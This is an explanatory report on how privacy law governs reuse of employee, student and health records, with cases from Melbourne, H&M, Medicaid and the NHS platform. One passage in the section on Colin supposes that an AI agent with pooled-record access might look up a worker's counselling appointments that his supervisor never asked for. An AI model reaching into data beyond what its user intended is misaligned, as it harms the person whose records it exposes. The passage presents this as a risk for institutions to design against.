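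Federal law treats records of addiction treatment more strictly than other health records. A patient can now give one consent for treatment, payment and healthcare operations, but nobody may use the records against the patient in legal proceedings without separate consent or a court order, as JD Supra's *HHS Compliance Deadline Approaching for Updated Part 2 Record Protections* explains. This protection still applies when the records pass to other organisations, which is true of few US privacy rules.

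### Employee records

No general federal law limits what a private employer may do with its own personnel records. FERPA does not cover most records about a university's staff, and HIPAA does not cover employment records a hospital keeps as an employer. An employer can usually combine an employee's time-clock entries, training history and door swipes and use them to assess that employee, but several federal laws restrict particular kinds of information.

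The Americans with Disabilities Act applies to employers with at least 15 workers. An employer may ask an employee about a disability or require a medical examination only if this is related to the job and necessary for the business. It must keep what it learns in separate medical files. It may tell supervisors about necessary restrictions or accommodations, such as a limit on heavy lifting, but generally not the diagnosis behind them. The requirement for separate files is one of the few US rules that make an institution keep records apart. It mainly covers what an employer learns by asking or examining, so it is unclear whether it applies to software that guesses from a pattern of absences that an employee is depressed.

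The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bars the same employers from using genetic information, which includes family medical history, in decisions about jobs. With narrow exceptions, they also may not ask for it or buy it. If Colin requests leave to care for his mother, who has Huntington's disease, the university may need a medical certificate for the leave, but it cannot let the certificate affect his promotion. An agent that summarises his whole file for a promotion panel could break this rule by including one sentence about why he was away.

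The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports, such as background checks, that an employer obtains from outside companies. The employer must tell the worker about the report in a separate document and get written permission. Before acting against the worker because of the report, it must give the worker a copy. These requirements don't apply when the employer analyses only its own records.

Software suppliers fall between those two situations. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that then interpreted the act for employers, advised that the act could cover scores that outside companies calculate from data about workers. The agency withdrew that advice in May 2025. The act did not change, so a worker could still argue in court that it covers such scores, but employers have less official guidance on when a supplier's score counts as a report.

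California comes closest to the European approach. The California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered workers' data since January 2023. A business must limit its use of personal information to what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" for the purpose it was collected for, or for another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context. Under the regulations, whether a purpose qualifies depends on what the person would reasonably expect, given their relationship with the business, the type of data and how clearly the business explained its plans. If a new purpose fails this test, the business needs the person's consent.

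In most states, no general privacy law would stop an employer from using a safety wristband's heart-rate readings to measure a worker's effort, although disability law might. In California, the worker could argue that he expected the wristband to be used for safety and that measuring effort is a different purpose. The employer's best answer would be that it clearly announced both purposes when it handed out the wristbands. Separate California rules on automated decisions will add duties for employers from January 2027.

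The act covers businesses run for profit, mainly those with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, so it does not apply to public universities or most private ones. The University of California follows an older state law, the Information Practices Act of 1977. That law lets employees of a state body receive personal information from its files if the information is relevant and necessary to their duties and related to the purpose for which the body acquired it. FERPA lacks the last condition. A student at the University of California could at least argue that the university collected her logins for teaching, not for withdrawals.

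### One person under all three sets of rules

Suppose Colin is also studying part-time for a degree at the university where he works in maintenance. In October he misses three evening classes and two shifts, and he visits the campus counselling centre once. The university has pooled its records of counselling appointments, class attendance and payroll.

Colin is a student as well as an employee, so FERPA covers his counselling record and HIPAA does not. Joint guidance from the two federal departments addresses this situation. If a colleague who was not a student visited the same centre, HIPAA would normally apply to the colleague's record, provided the centre bills insurers electronically. HIPAA would also normally apply if Colin went to the university's hospital, because such hospitals generally treat students as members of the public. Which law covers a conversation can therefore depend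 on whether the patient is a student and where the conversation took place.

Colin's payroll record is harder to classify. FERPA excludes records that relate to someone only as an employee, provided they are not available for any other purpose. Once student advisers can query his payroll record, the university can no longer easily claim that exclusion. Pooling could then give him new rights over the record. If Ines had a campus job reserved for students, her payroll record would be an education record from the beginning.

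| Use of the pool | Position under federal law |
|---|---|
| Colin's counsellor discusses him with the centre's psychiatrist | Allowed as treatment |
| Managers study his shifts and pay for patterns of absence | Allowed, subject to discrimination law |
| His academic adviser sees the missed classes | Allowed if the university's criteria cover advisers |
| His adviser sees the counselling visit | Depends on the university's criteria, and state confidentiality law may forbid it |
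| Payroll staff compare his class attendance with the hours he claimed | Depends on the university's criteria |
| His supervisor looks up the counselling visit to explain the missed shifts | Barred without his consent on any ordinary reading |
| The university hospital sends his chart to his supervisor | Barred without his written authorisation |

The supervisor has no educational interest in the counselling visit, and searching for it looks much like the kind of medical inquiry that disability law restricts. But if he asks an agent with access to the whole pool why Colin has missed two shifts, the agent might check Colin's appointments because they are relevant, even if the supervisor didn't intend that. The university has to prevent this before anyone asks, by keeping the counselling data out of reach of any agent that works for supervisors.

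The payroll check is harder to judge. If Colin was in class at 6 p.m. while claiming to be at work, the university has a fair reason to find out. An investigator needs the attendance record to do the job, so the Department of Education's description of a legitimate interest seems to fit, even though the interest has little to do with education. The university could settle the question by stating in its annual notice whether staff may use education records in employment matters.

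### Fast sharing and broad purposes

The case for the American approach is clearest in an emergency department. A doctor with an unconscious patient cannot weigh five factors before asking for a chart, and a hospital that stops to select the relevant pages may leave out an important allergy. A role-based rule is quick to apply because staff only need to know that the person asking is treating the patient. Delay is a milder problem in advising, but a student success coach would still help far fewer students if each look-up needed separate approval.

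FERPA's emergency exception lets a university disclose records to anyone who needs them to protect a student or others from a significant threat. This would cover an urgent search for a missing student. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Education will not second-guess the university's decision if it had a rational basis.

These are good reasons to let people share records quickly for care and safety, but weaker ones for letting the institution decide on other internal uses. Nobody needs a dropout score or a timesheet investigation within minutes, and the university could write down its purpose first. European hospitals share charts quickly under the GDPR, which allows the use of health data for care, so fast treatment does not require loose rules for other uses.

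Critics object that the internal purposes are too broad to restrain much. *Students, Power, and Technology* (Sloane, Duus and Ross, 2025) describes universities that use dining-hall entries and time spent eating to identify students who seem isolated. The University of North Carolina installed attendance sensors without telling staff or students, and a dean removed one by hand. George Washington University apologised in 2022 for monitoring people's locations without their consent. A university could describe any of these projects as student support or campus planning, and FERPA would give students little basis for disputing that description.

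Sloane and colleagues propose elected student technology councils that would advise universities before they buy or introduce such systems. A council could give students a rare chance to question a vague definition of legitimate educational interest, but the university could still go ahead against its advice.

The breadth of these definitions matters more when a university uses agents. A legitimate educational interest depends on someone's responsibilities, and one adviser's job involves a limited number of students and records. A university can assign advising, housing, financial aid and conduct to a single agent, then argue that the agent needs the records for all four. FERPA does not specifically forbid this if the university's criteria allow it and its access controls are reasonable.

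A student who thinks the criteria are too broad cannot sue under FERPA, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that the act gives individuals no rights they can enforce in court. The student can complain to the Department of Education, which can order changes or withhold federal money if the university's policy or practice breaks the law. However, a university that follows its own broad definition may not be breaking the law.

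## How records gathered for one purpose come to serve another

Records can come to serve a new purpose in at least three ways. An institution may reuse its own records in a crisis, managers may add to a set of notes for years until it serves a different purpose, or an outside authority may ask for the data. There are well-documented cases of these at the University of Melbourne, the clothing company H&M and the US health insurance programme Medicaid respectively, and none required an AI agent.

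### A sit-in at the University of Melbourne

In 2016, Australian journalists reported that the University of Melbourne was analysing people's movements through its Wi-Fi. The university replied that it looked only at aggregate data, to learn how people used the campus, and that there was "no way of identifying them individually". It said it would need people's permission if it ever wanted to identify them. Academics warned at the time that the purpose could change. *Investigation into the use of surveillance by the University of Melbourne* (2025), a report by the state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, describes how the purpose changed.

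In May 2024, protesters occupied the university's Arts West Building and said they would stay until the university met their demands. By the university's count, the sit-in affected 814 classes and 16,950 students. After a safety inspection found overcrowding, damage, and obstructed emergency exits and firefighting equipment, the university closed the building. On 20 May it ordered everyone to leave, on its website and over the public address system, and warned that anyone who stayed could face suspension, discipline or the police. The last protesters left by the end of 22 May.

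On the day of the order, staff proposed using Wi-Fi data to find out who had stayed, and the chief information officer approved the idea. The discussion was mostly verbal. The university's General Counsel advised on the proposal without knowing that a technical fault had probably kept new users from seeing the Wi-Fi terms of use since April 2023.

Investigators then joined three sets of records. The Wi-Fi logs gave them the usernames of people who had connected in the building between 20 and 23 May. They used each student's username to find the photograph on their student card. The connection times showed which parts of the CCTV footage to watch, and investigators compared the faces in it with the photographs. They matched the records exactly by username, and a person checked the result.

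The university identified 22 students in this way and charged 20 of them with disobeying a reasonable direction and misusing university property. It upheld both allegations against 18 students and one against another, and dismissed the remaining case. Each of the 19 received a reprimand and caution.

For staff, investigators searched Wi-Fi and CCTV records from the whole sit-in, which began on 15 May. They then searched the email accounts of 10 employees for 16 terms. Based on the emails, they dropped six of the ten. Of the other four, three received written warnings and one explained the visit to the building in an informal conversation. The Wi-Fi and CCTV records had put all ten on the shortlist, so location data alone would have been a poor guide to who had defied the order.

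UMSU's *Policy Consultation Feedback* (2026), a submission by the university's student union, describes a student, called Noah in the submission, who says he was mistakenly caught up in a misconduct case over a protest. He had no internet at home and did most of his work on campus. He asked a security guard whether he could enter Arts West, then worked on an assignment there with his headphones on until his class. Weeks later he received a misconduct notice. The committee used a record of his location and Wi-Fi use to place him at the protest, and found against him despite his explanation.

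The union gives only Noah's side, so it is hard to know what else the committee considered. But the method was bound to work better on some people than on others. A student who depends on campus Wi-Fi leaves many connection records, while a protester who had turned off their phone's Wi-Fi would have given investigators no username to start from.

### Why the Wi-Fi search broke the law and the cameras did not

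The university has to follow the Information Privacy Principles in Victoria's Privacy and Data Protection Act 2014. Principle 1.3 requires an organisation to take reasonable steps to tell people why it is collecting their information. Principle 2.1 allows the organisation to use the information only for the purpose it collected it for (the *primary purpose*) or for a *secondary purpose* on a short list of exceptions. Under the GDPR, a controller weighs several factors instead.

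The university argued that five documents had given students and staff enough notice. Three of them, the property policy and two privacy statements, did not mention Wi-Fi location. The Wi-Fi terms and the IT policy mentioned investigations, but in passages about misuse of the network. Rachel Dixon, Victoria's Privacy and Data Protection Deputy Commissioner, found that using the data to work out where someone had been was surveillance and needed "clear, explicit, and unambiguous" notice. Even a student who had read all five documents would probably not have understood that the university could use the data this way.

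The university argued that its primary purposes for collecting Wi-Fi data included investigating breaches of any university policy and controlling who entered its property. Dixon accepted only that it collected the data to provide access to the network and keep it secure. The university continuously logged the location of every connected user but had never before used those logs to establish someone's location in a misconduct case, so it could hardly have been collecting them for that purpose. Under this reasoning, an institution cannot justify a new use by claiming afterwards that it was one of the original purposes.

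That left the exceptions, one of which allows a secondary use that is related to the primary purpose and that people would reasonably expect. Tracing an attack on the network might qualify, but Dixon found that locating protesters was too remote from running the Wi-Fi. The university didn't explain how the two were related. It relied on its policies to show that people should have expected the search, but it had publicly said in 2016 that it would not identify individuals, which gave it a greater duty to tell people when it changed its mind.

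Another exception covers uses that are a necessary part of investigating suspected unlawful activity. Dixon accepted that the students might have acted unlawfully, because the university's regulations count as legislation, but the staff's alleged misconduct was a breach of their employment terms. Trespass and property damage are crimes, but the university had not used the Wi-Fi data to investigate either.

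The harder question was whether the search was necessary. The university said that without the Wi-Fi data, its staff would have had to watch far more CCTV footage, which would have taken more labour, intruded more on people's privacy and made mistaken identity more likely. This is a good argument, because watching everyone who passed through a building is not obviously less intrusive than watching a few selected minutes.

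Dixon accepted that the data had probably made the investigation faster and cheaper, but held that a search can be useful without being necessary. The test was whether the intrusion was proportionate to the aim. The university had located students through a service they used for other reasons, which Dixon considered a significant intrusion and probably a serious breach of trust. Dixon thought that keeping good order on campus was a legitimate aim, but not important enough to justify the intrusion, even if the university had no other way to identify some of the students. Under this test, an institution sometimes has to let a breach of its rules go unpunished.

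The breach was serious because of how many people it affected and how it affected each of them. The CCTV use was lawful because the university had installed the cameras to detect unlawful or antisocial behaviour and manage its property, had told people so, and then used the footage for that purpose. The two cases differed in what people knew about the purpose. The sensitivity of the data had little to do with it, since footage of someone's face can reveal more than a log entry.

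The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner explains its finding on the emails less fully. It found no breach, but criticised how the university had authorised the search, which took place after the urgency of the protest had passed. The search was at least limited to ten accounts and a list of terms. Staff also saw wording from the IT policy whenever they logged in to a university computer, though it is unclear how much this affected the finding.

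### The university's defence and its new policy

The University of Melbourne's chief operating officer, Katerina Kapobassis, accepted in a university statement that it could have given clearer notice, but maintained that the Wi-Fi search was "reasonable and proportionate" given the need to keep people safe and continue teaching. The university also denied breaching the privacy principles, according to iTnews' *University of Melbourne reprimanded for using wi-fi data to identify protesters*.

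Obstructed fire exits in an overcrowded building are dangerous, and thousands of students who took no part in the disruption had lost classes. But the university used the Wi-Fi data to discipline people for staying, not to clear the exits. Its stronger argument is deterrence, because a university that cannot identify people who ignore an order to leave may find the next order harder to enforce.

Dixon could have issued a compliance notice, which orders an organisation to take particular steps by a deadline. The regulator drafted one and showed it to the university, which had already taken some of the steps and promised to complete the rest. None of the steps dealt with the 19 reprimands. Dixon decided the notice was unnecessary, but remained concerned and asked for evidence that the work had been done.

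The University of Melbourne rewrote its Wi-Fi terms to explicitly allow it to locate people in misconduct investigations unrelated to the network. From 24 March 2025, it asked students to accept or decline the new terms. Students now have the notice they lacked before, but the university can also defend a similar search more easily in future. UMSU told worried students in an explainer that "none of this is really new" and that the university was being more explicit about what it already did. Human Rights Watch and two other rights groups objected to the terms because they allow surveillance of every user without any suspicion of wrongdoing (*University of Melbourne urged to drop repressive anti protest and surveillance*, 2025). Students can decline, but someone like Noah would then lose his main internet connection.

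The consultation draft of the University of Melbourne's *Surveillance Policy* also created a public register of approved surveillance and required senior staff to approve anything outside it. Approvers had to consider human rights and decide whether the use was "reasonably proportionate". The draft exempted several activities, including IT security, business continuity and internal audit. It also exempted data used to monitor attendance or support students, unless the university later used the data to investigate someone.

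UMSU called the draft "little more than an internal authorisation framework". It objected that almost anything could count as a "legitimate University purpose", that all the approvers worked for the university, and that they could give standing approvals instead of considering each case. It wanted a stricter test of necessity and an independent panel that included elected students. It also asked for a ban on using surveillance to identify people at lawful protests, with narrow exceptions for serious risks. The union was especially worried about matching data across systems and wanted to prohibit it except in serious matters.

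The University of Melbourne says on its page about the adopted policy that the policy adds no new surveillance and protects against "scope creep". It says it knows of no other university in Victoria with a dedicated policy of this kind. A written approval and a public register improve on a mostly verbal decision made in a day. But after the consultation, the university added another exemption, for work to protect academic integrity.

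The University of Melbourne's *Register of Approved Surveillance Activities* took effect on 24 July 2026. It allows staff to combine video with door records and network data to locate a person when investigating unauthorised access, or to confirm someone's identity when investigating possible misconduct. Investigators did something close to this in May 2024. The main remaining safeguard is that the search must be reasonably proportionate, and the university makes that judgement first. In 2025 the university still maintained that the original search had met this standard, although the regulator had found that it had not. Under the new policy, a similar decision would probably be better documented, but the outcome might be the same.

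The best moment to stop the 2024 search was on 20 May, between the proposal and the approval. Staff checked that day whether the wording of university policies would allow it, but gave only superficial attention to principle 2.1. A short written assessment by someone outside the dispute could have revealed both the 2016 assurance and the fault in the terms of use. Earlier, the university could have made it impossible for anyone to break the assurance under pressure by deleting usernames from its location records once it no longer needed them to run the network.

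### Years of notes at H&M

Supervisors at H&M's service centre in Nuremberg, Germany, built up records about their staff over at least five years, with no single day on which particular people made a decision, as there was in Melbourne. In October 2020, the data protection authority in Hamburg, where the company that ran the centre is registered, fined the company €35.3 million. The European Data Protection Board's *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (2020) reproduces the authority's account.

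Team leaders held a "Welcome Back Talk" with employees who returned from holiday or sick leave, even after a short absence. Afterwards, the team leaders often wrote down what the employee had done on holiday, or their symptoms and diagnosis. Some supervisors also learned about family problems and religious beliefs from casual conversations, and recorded some of what they heard. They kept the notes permanently on a network drive. Some notes were very detailed and followed a problem in an employee's life over a long period.

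Up to 50 other managers could read some of these notes. The company combined the information with close assessments of each person's work to build profiles, which it used in employment decisions. An employee might have mentioned an illness to explain an absence to one team leader, without knowing that a manager they had never met could read about it when considering their future at the company.

The practice came to light in October 2019, when a configuration error made the notes accessible to the whole company for several hours. The Hamburg commissioner learned of the notes from press reports, ordered H&M to freeze the drive, and then obtained about 60 gigabytes of data. Witnesses confirmed what the data showed.

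Supervisors should not have written some of this down at all, so the case is not only one of function creep. The conversations could have been kind and useful. A team leader who knows that someone has a bad back can find them a better chair, and may need to keep a note of the arrangement. That note doesn't need to include a diagnosis, and a manager in another team doesn't need to see it.

H&M had its clearest chance to check the practice when supervisors began keeping the notes on a drive that other managers could open, because somebody had to set up the folder and decide who could read it. A rule allowing team leaders to record only the practical arrangement, and requiring them to delete it when it was no longer needed, would have kept most of the material from accumulating. If that failed, H&M could still have required managers to show an employee any note they intended to use in a decision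 about that employee's job. The first manager to do so would probably have exposed the practice years earlier.

H&M apologised and agreed to pay the affected employees considerable compensation, which the commissioner called an unprecedented acknowledgement of responsibility. It also appointed a data protection coordinator, introduced monthly updates on data protection, and promised a consistent way of handling employees' requests to see their data. These measures address the lack of anyone assigned to look at the whole collection, which had let the notes grow.

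### Medicaid and immigration enforcement

Even a careful institution may face an outside demand for its records. Medicaid provides public health insurance to people with low incomes. States run it with the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the health department, HHS. Applicants give their address, date of birth and immigration status so that officials can check their eligibility. People in the country unlawfully cannot enrol in full Medicaid, but it can pay for their emergency treatment, so its files include some of them.

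The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) had long had a policy against sharing patients' data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for immigration enforcement, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The government had explicitly told enrollees that it would not use their information this way, according to the Economic Policy Institute. It reversed the policy in 2025, and California and other states sued on 1 July.

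According to The Washington Times (2025), the government argued legally that ICE has always had the authority to request data from other agencies for legitimate law enforcement. US immigration law does require federal agencies to give immigration authorities information about the identity and location of noncitizens on request. The government also has a legitimate interest in enforcing immigration law, and an address reveals much less than a medical history.

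On 12 August 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily blocked the use of Medicaid data from the 20 states then in the case for immigration enforcement. He found that the agencies had not gone through a reasoned process before abandoning their old policy, and warned that using the data for enforcement "threatens to significantly disrupt the operation of Medicaid" (quoted in The HIPAA Journal). People may avoid hospitals if they fear a visit will lead officers to their home, including citizens who live with someone at risk of deportation.

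The ruling blocked sharing only temporarily. HHS and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, published documents explaining their new policy, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered them in a second order on 29 December 2025. Chhabria now allowed the agencies to share basic details of people who were in the country unlawfully, but kept wider sharing blocked because the agencies had not given good enough reasons for it. Axios' *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules* (2025) quotes a reaction from the states' side expressing disappointment that some sharing was allowed and relief that the rest remained blocked.

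The order depends on telling who is in the country lawfully, which soon proved difficult. CMS sent ICE a large data set, and on 26 March 2026 the states asked the judge to enforce the order, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Improper Sharing of Medicaid Data with ICE*. They said the government would not confirm whether the data included citizens and permanent residents, or explain how it decided who was lawfully present. *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 30 April, the government agreed to stop using the data of 22 states for immigration enforcement until the judge clarified the limits.

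In July, court filings showed that Medicaid officials had improperly shared data about millions of people with ICE. ICE had then passed the data to Palantir, a data analytics company, according to *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026).

Judge Chhabria returned to the definition on 3 September 2026. *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (Becker's) reports that he barred ICE from the data of people with valid, unexpired visas. He was sceptical about giving ICE the data of two other groups with temporary protection from deportation: people who arrived as children (DACA) and people from countries in crisis (Temporary Protected Status). *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* (Law360) adds that he ordered the states and the government to agree on the scope of the injunction. The two sides do not appear to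 have announced an agreement by early December.

| Medicaid data from the 22 states | May ICE receive it? |
|---|---|
| Citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, birth date and Medicaid number of people in the country unlawfully | Yes |
| Medical records of the same people | No |
| Any data about citizens and permanent residents | No |
| Any data about people with valid, unexpired visas | No |
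| Data about people with DACA or Temporary Protected Status | Unsettled |

The injunction is in place only while the case continues, and its limits apply only to the states that sued. The dispute over lawful presence is a more serious version of Rowan University's trouble with the word "freshmen". One agency sends another a list based on a definition they have not settled, and a person misclassified as a result may be arrested instead of miscounted.

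The time for a check was before CMS released the first file, when an official could have required ICE to put its legal basis in writing, settled the definition of lawful presence, and sent only the permitted fields for the permitted people. After the release, the judge could forbid ICE to use the data but had to rely on the agencies to report what they had sent and where it had gone. A second check, before ICE passed the data to Palantir, would have limited the damage.

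Internal rules give people less protection against this route than against the other two. Melbourne's surveillance policy, for example, exempts activities that the law requires or authorises, including reasonable help to the police. An institution can challenge a demand or insist on a narrow reading of it, but it usually has to hand over what the law requires. Its most dependable protection is to hold only the data it needs. Medicaid needs addresses and immigration status, but a university can probably do without an old log of where its students have been.

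### The labour an agent would remove

People did the work in all three cases, so we can only infer what an agent would have changed. In Melbourne, an agent with access to the Wi-Fi logs and card photographs could probably have produced a list of names, faces and connection times within minutes, and updated it during the sit-in. Someone would still have had to watch the footage, unless the university had also given the agent facial recognition. An agent could also have read whole mailboxes instead of searching them for 16 terms.

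To search staff emails, human resources had to ask the director of enterprise technology, who wanted more details and pointed out that the chief information officer had to approve the request. The officer approved it, but at least two people outside human resources had to consider it. If human resources had an agent that could already open mailboxes, nobody else would need to know about the search.

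At H&M, supervisors had to write up each conversation, and a manager who wanted to use the notes had to find and read them. Software can already transcribe meetings and add notes to a person's record, as in the University of Arizona's pilot. An agent could summarise years of such notes in a few seconds, even for a manager who had not thought to look for them.

An agent would make less difference to the Medicaid transfer than to the slow work that follows, because ordinary software already copies millions of records at once. After the transfer, someone has to match the records to other databases, work out which address is current and decide whom to look for first. An agent could do much of this, but it would also make the usual matching errors, and officers might then go to the home of someone with a similar name and the same birth date.

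Institutions are likely to search their records more often when a search takes less work. The University of Melbourne used its Wi-Fi logs to identify people after an occupation that had disrupted classes for thousands of students, and it argued that using CCTV alone would have taken much more work. If the same search took a minute, a university might also use it to find out who had smoked in a stairwell. That would fail the regulator's proportionality test, but a regulator sees few of the searches that institutions make.

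Human slowness was a weak safeguard in these cases. Melbourne went from proposal to approval within a day, and H&M's managers had years to reconsider but did not. An agent could have helped if the institution had built it to record the purpose of each search and stop when that purpose was not on an approved list. At Melbourne, where authorisation was largely verbal, this would at least have forced someone to write down the search's purpose before opening the logs.

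## Stated purposes in shared health records

Some health systems already require people to give a purpose before they can see a patient's records. The NHS in England promised such a check on the platform that connects its hospital data, then planned to relax it for some outside engineers. In the United States, hospitals exchange records through networks in which every request includes a code for its purpose. Epic, the patient-record company, alleges that several businesses obtained nearly 300,000 records by giving a false purpose.

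### England's Federated Data Platform

The person booking a patient's operation may have to check one system for what the patient needs and another for a free operating theatre. The NHS Federated Data Platform shows both together. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, describes it as a linked overlay, not a central database. In November 2023, NHS England, the health service's national body, awarded the contract to a group led by Palantir, which later received Medicaid data from ICE.

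The platform consists of many separate versions, called *instances*. Each participating hospital trust and each integrated care board (the body that plans and pays for care in one area) has its own instance and is the controller of the data in it. NHS England runs a national instance for planning. Harold's hospital therefore decides who can see his chart on its instance. A national planner should see only records without his name or NHS number.

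Those records can still be detailed. *Why Palantir's UK Health Data System Matters Beyond Surveillance Fears* (Yan and Sethi, 2026) describes the platform's "Person Ontology", which gives each patient a unique code and links their records from different care settings. Data with codes in place of names are *pseudonymised*. The ICO warns against confusing pseudonymisation with anonymisation, because someone with the right information can reverse pseudonymisation.

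NHS England's *Contract explainer* promises "strict role and purpose based access controls". Role-based controls limit access according to a person's job, and purpose-based controls also consider why they want the data. For example, a theatre scheduler could open a patient's record to book his operation, but not to find volunteers for a study. Palantir is a data processor, and the contract forbids it to sell NHS data or use the data to train AI models.

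### Direct care and the national opt-out

Patients in England can register a *national data opt-out*, which stops organisations from using their confidential health information for research and planning, with some exceptions. The opt-out does not apply to *direct care*, which a 2013 review for the government, led by Fiona Caldicott, defined as work to prevent, investigate or treat illness in individuals. The professionals who provide this care, and their teams, must have a legitimate relationship with the patient.

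The distinction comes from the law of confidentiality. If Harold accepts a referral to a heart clinic, he can expect the clinic's staff to read the referral letter, so they don't need to ask him again. They also could not treat him safely without it. He has not agreed in the same way to the use of his records for research or planning, and the opt-out gives him some say over those uses.

Opting out therefore doesn't remove Harold's records from his hospital's instance, where booking his operation counts as direct care. If the hospital used his identifiable record to forecast next year's demand for heart surgery, that would be planning, and the opt-out would normally apply. The opt-out doesn't apply to anonymous data, so its effect on the national instance depends partly on whether coded records count as anonymous.

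Harold does not decide which uses count as direct care, and some are hard to classify. A tool that sorts referrals by urgency helps the clinic treat each patient, but it also shows managers where demand is growing. Calling everything the tool does "direct care" would leave the opt-out with little effect. But excluding patients who opted out would be worse for them if it meant nobody noticed an urgent referral.

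### When applying for access became inconvenient

Some national data pass through the National Data Integration Tenant, where records still identify patients, before NHS England replaces names with codes. Anyone who worked in the tenant had to apply for access to specific data sets. In April 2026, a senior NHS data official wrote an internal briefing about a new "admin" role whose holders would not have to make those applications. Digital Health News' *Palantir to be granted ‘unlimited access’ to NHS patient data* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, says the role would cover staff from Palantir and possibly consultancy firms.

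NHS England originally intended such broad access only for its own security-cleared employees. According to the briefing, outside workers asked for the same permissions because applying for each one was "too inconvenient". Their complaint may have been fair, since an engineer tracing a fault across 30 data sets could lose days to paperwork while hospitals wait for correct figures.

But each application also required the applicant to specify the data they needed and gave someone else a chance to refuse. With the admin role, NHS England would approve a person once, and they could then open any record in the environment. The briefing acknowledged a "risk of loss of public confidence" and recommended a cap on the number of outside administrators, time limits and regular reviews. These measures would limit how many people had broad access and for how long, but wouldn't restore the check on why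 they opened a particular data set.

NHS England told Digital Health News that it audits access regularly, and that outside staff need government security clearance and a director's approval. Palantir said that using the data for anything outside the customer's instructions would be illegal and "technically impossible due to granular access controls overseen by the NHS". Such use would be illegal whatever role Palantir's staff have, but the claim that it is technically impossible is harder to reconcile with a role that gives its holder unlimited access. Inside that environment, an audit could reveal misuse afterwards, but the controls would do little to prevent it.

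Saif Abed, a cybersecurity adviser, warned that malware on one administrator's computer, or one dishonest insider, could cause an enormous breach. Either could happen even if Palantir kept all its promises.

NHS England had also misinformed the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on the use of confidential health data, about this access. Its documents incorrectly described who could see identifiable records in parts of the platform, according to Digital Health News' *FDP ‘here to stay’ says Patel as Palantir contract faces review*. An independent adviser can offer little protection if the safeguards it assesses differ from the real ones. The Guardian asked how Palantir's staff had gained access that it had not known about. By June 2026, the health minister Preet Kaur Gill had apologised for NHS England's handling of the information.

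Nirav Patel, who leads demand and delivery for the programme at NHS England, replied to critics that the data remain under NHS control "at all times". He said Palantir would break its contract and the law if it used the data for its own purposes. This is a good answer to the fear that Palantir will take the data for itself, but a weaker one to the fear that a future government will tell Palantir how to use them. Yan and Sethi report that Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's British business, has said the company would comply if a government led by the Reform party wanted to use NHS data to target people by immigration status.

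Tom Bartlett, an NHS technologist who helped build the platform and supports it, said that he worries about this too, and that removing Palantir would not remove the danger. But he questioned whether the answer is to keep the data in such a bad state that nobody can use them for good or ill. One response is to separate the hospital instances from the national ones. A hospital needs only its own records to schedule an operation, while a search for people by immigration status would be much easier with a national profile of every patient. NHS England could therefore hold less linked data nationally and keep most of the scheduling benefits.

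### New AI tools and an outgoing supplier

NHS England plans to use AI on the federated data platform to schedule operating theatres, sort referrals and draft discharge summaries. Digital Health News' *NHS to expand AI use through federated data platform* (2026) quotes a leaked memo by Ming Tang, NHS England's interim chief digital and information officer. The Demand Centre tool went live in March and had already helped North West London sort 26,544 referrals. Staff had uploaded more than 6,900 of these by hand.

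According to the memo, every trust and care board on the platform will also get access to large language models to develop their own tools, which will work with the platform's shared data definitions. Writing a discharge summary requires only the records of one patient's stay, but a general assistant connected to the same data could answer questions about every patient. Each trust will have to decide which of those questions count as direct care, and the answer could change from one prompt to the next.

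By June 2026, 170 trusts had signed up to the platform, 139 were using it and 137 reported benefits, according to NHS England. It had reached 86% of acute hospital trusts, just above its target. These figures don't measure how large the benefits were. The Financial Times found that one trust accounted for most of the outpatient waiting-list removals that NHS England cited. An article in The BMJ, a medical journal, used internal NHS data to argue that hospitals with and without the platform had improved by similar amounts as they recovered from the pandemic. Mosley called it "technically accurate, engineered to mislead".

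On 16 November, the health minister James Frith told MPs that the government would extend Palantir's NHS data platform contract by two years and end it in 2029 (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now*). Two parliamentary committees had wanted it to end sooner. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination", while Palantir called it good news for patients. The government will start looking for a new supplier in the second half of 2027 and has not said whether Palantir may bid. Imperial College London is leading an independent review of the platform, but its final report is due in 2029, probably too late to influence the choice of supplier.

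### How an American request carries its purpose

Two sets of rules, or *frameworks*, govern much of the exchange of patient records between American health organisations. Private organisations created Carequality, whose members exchange about 1.2 billion documents a month. Congress created TEFCA, the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement. Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Welcomes VA and Defense Health to TEFCA to Unify Care* that TEFCA connects more than 110,000 clinical sites, now that the veterans' and military health services have joined.

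Suppose Ines breaks her wrist while visiting her parents, and a clinic there wants her records from the hospital near her university. The request goes through roughly these steps:

1. Before it can ask for anything, the clinic joins through an approved intermediary. Carequality's term for this company is an *implementer*, and TEFCA's is a *Qualified Health Information Network*. The intermediary signs a contract with the clinic and is responsible for checking it.
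2. The clinic's software sends Ines's name, birth date and other details, and the hospital's software looks for a matching patient.
3. The request includes a statement of which organisation is asking and for what purpose. TEFCA has codes for treatment, payment, health care operations, public health, decisions about government benefits, and people's access to their own records.
4. The hospital's software checks that the request came through a trusted connection and that the hospital answers requests with that code. It then lists the available documents, and the clinic's software retrieves the ones it wants.

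At no point does anyone at the hospital have to ask whether Ines is at the clinic, which keeps the exchange fast.

The treatment code gives requesters access to most records because members must generally answer treatment requests but can refuse many other kinds. Treatment requests are also exempt from HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard, so a hospital can release the whole chart. A business that wants records for another reason therefore has a strong incentive to enter "treatment".

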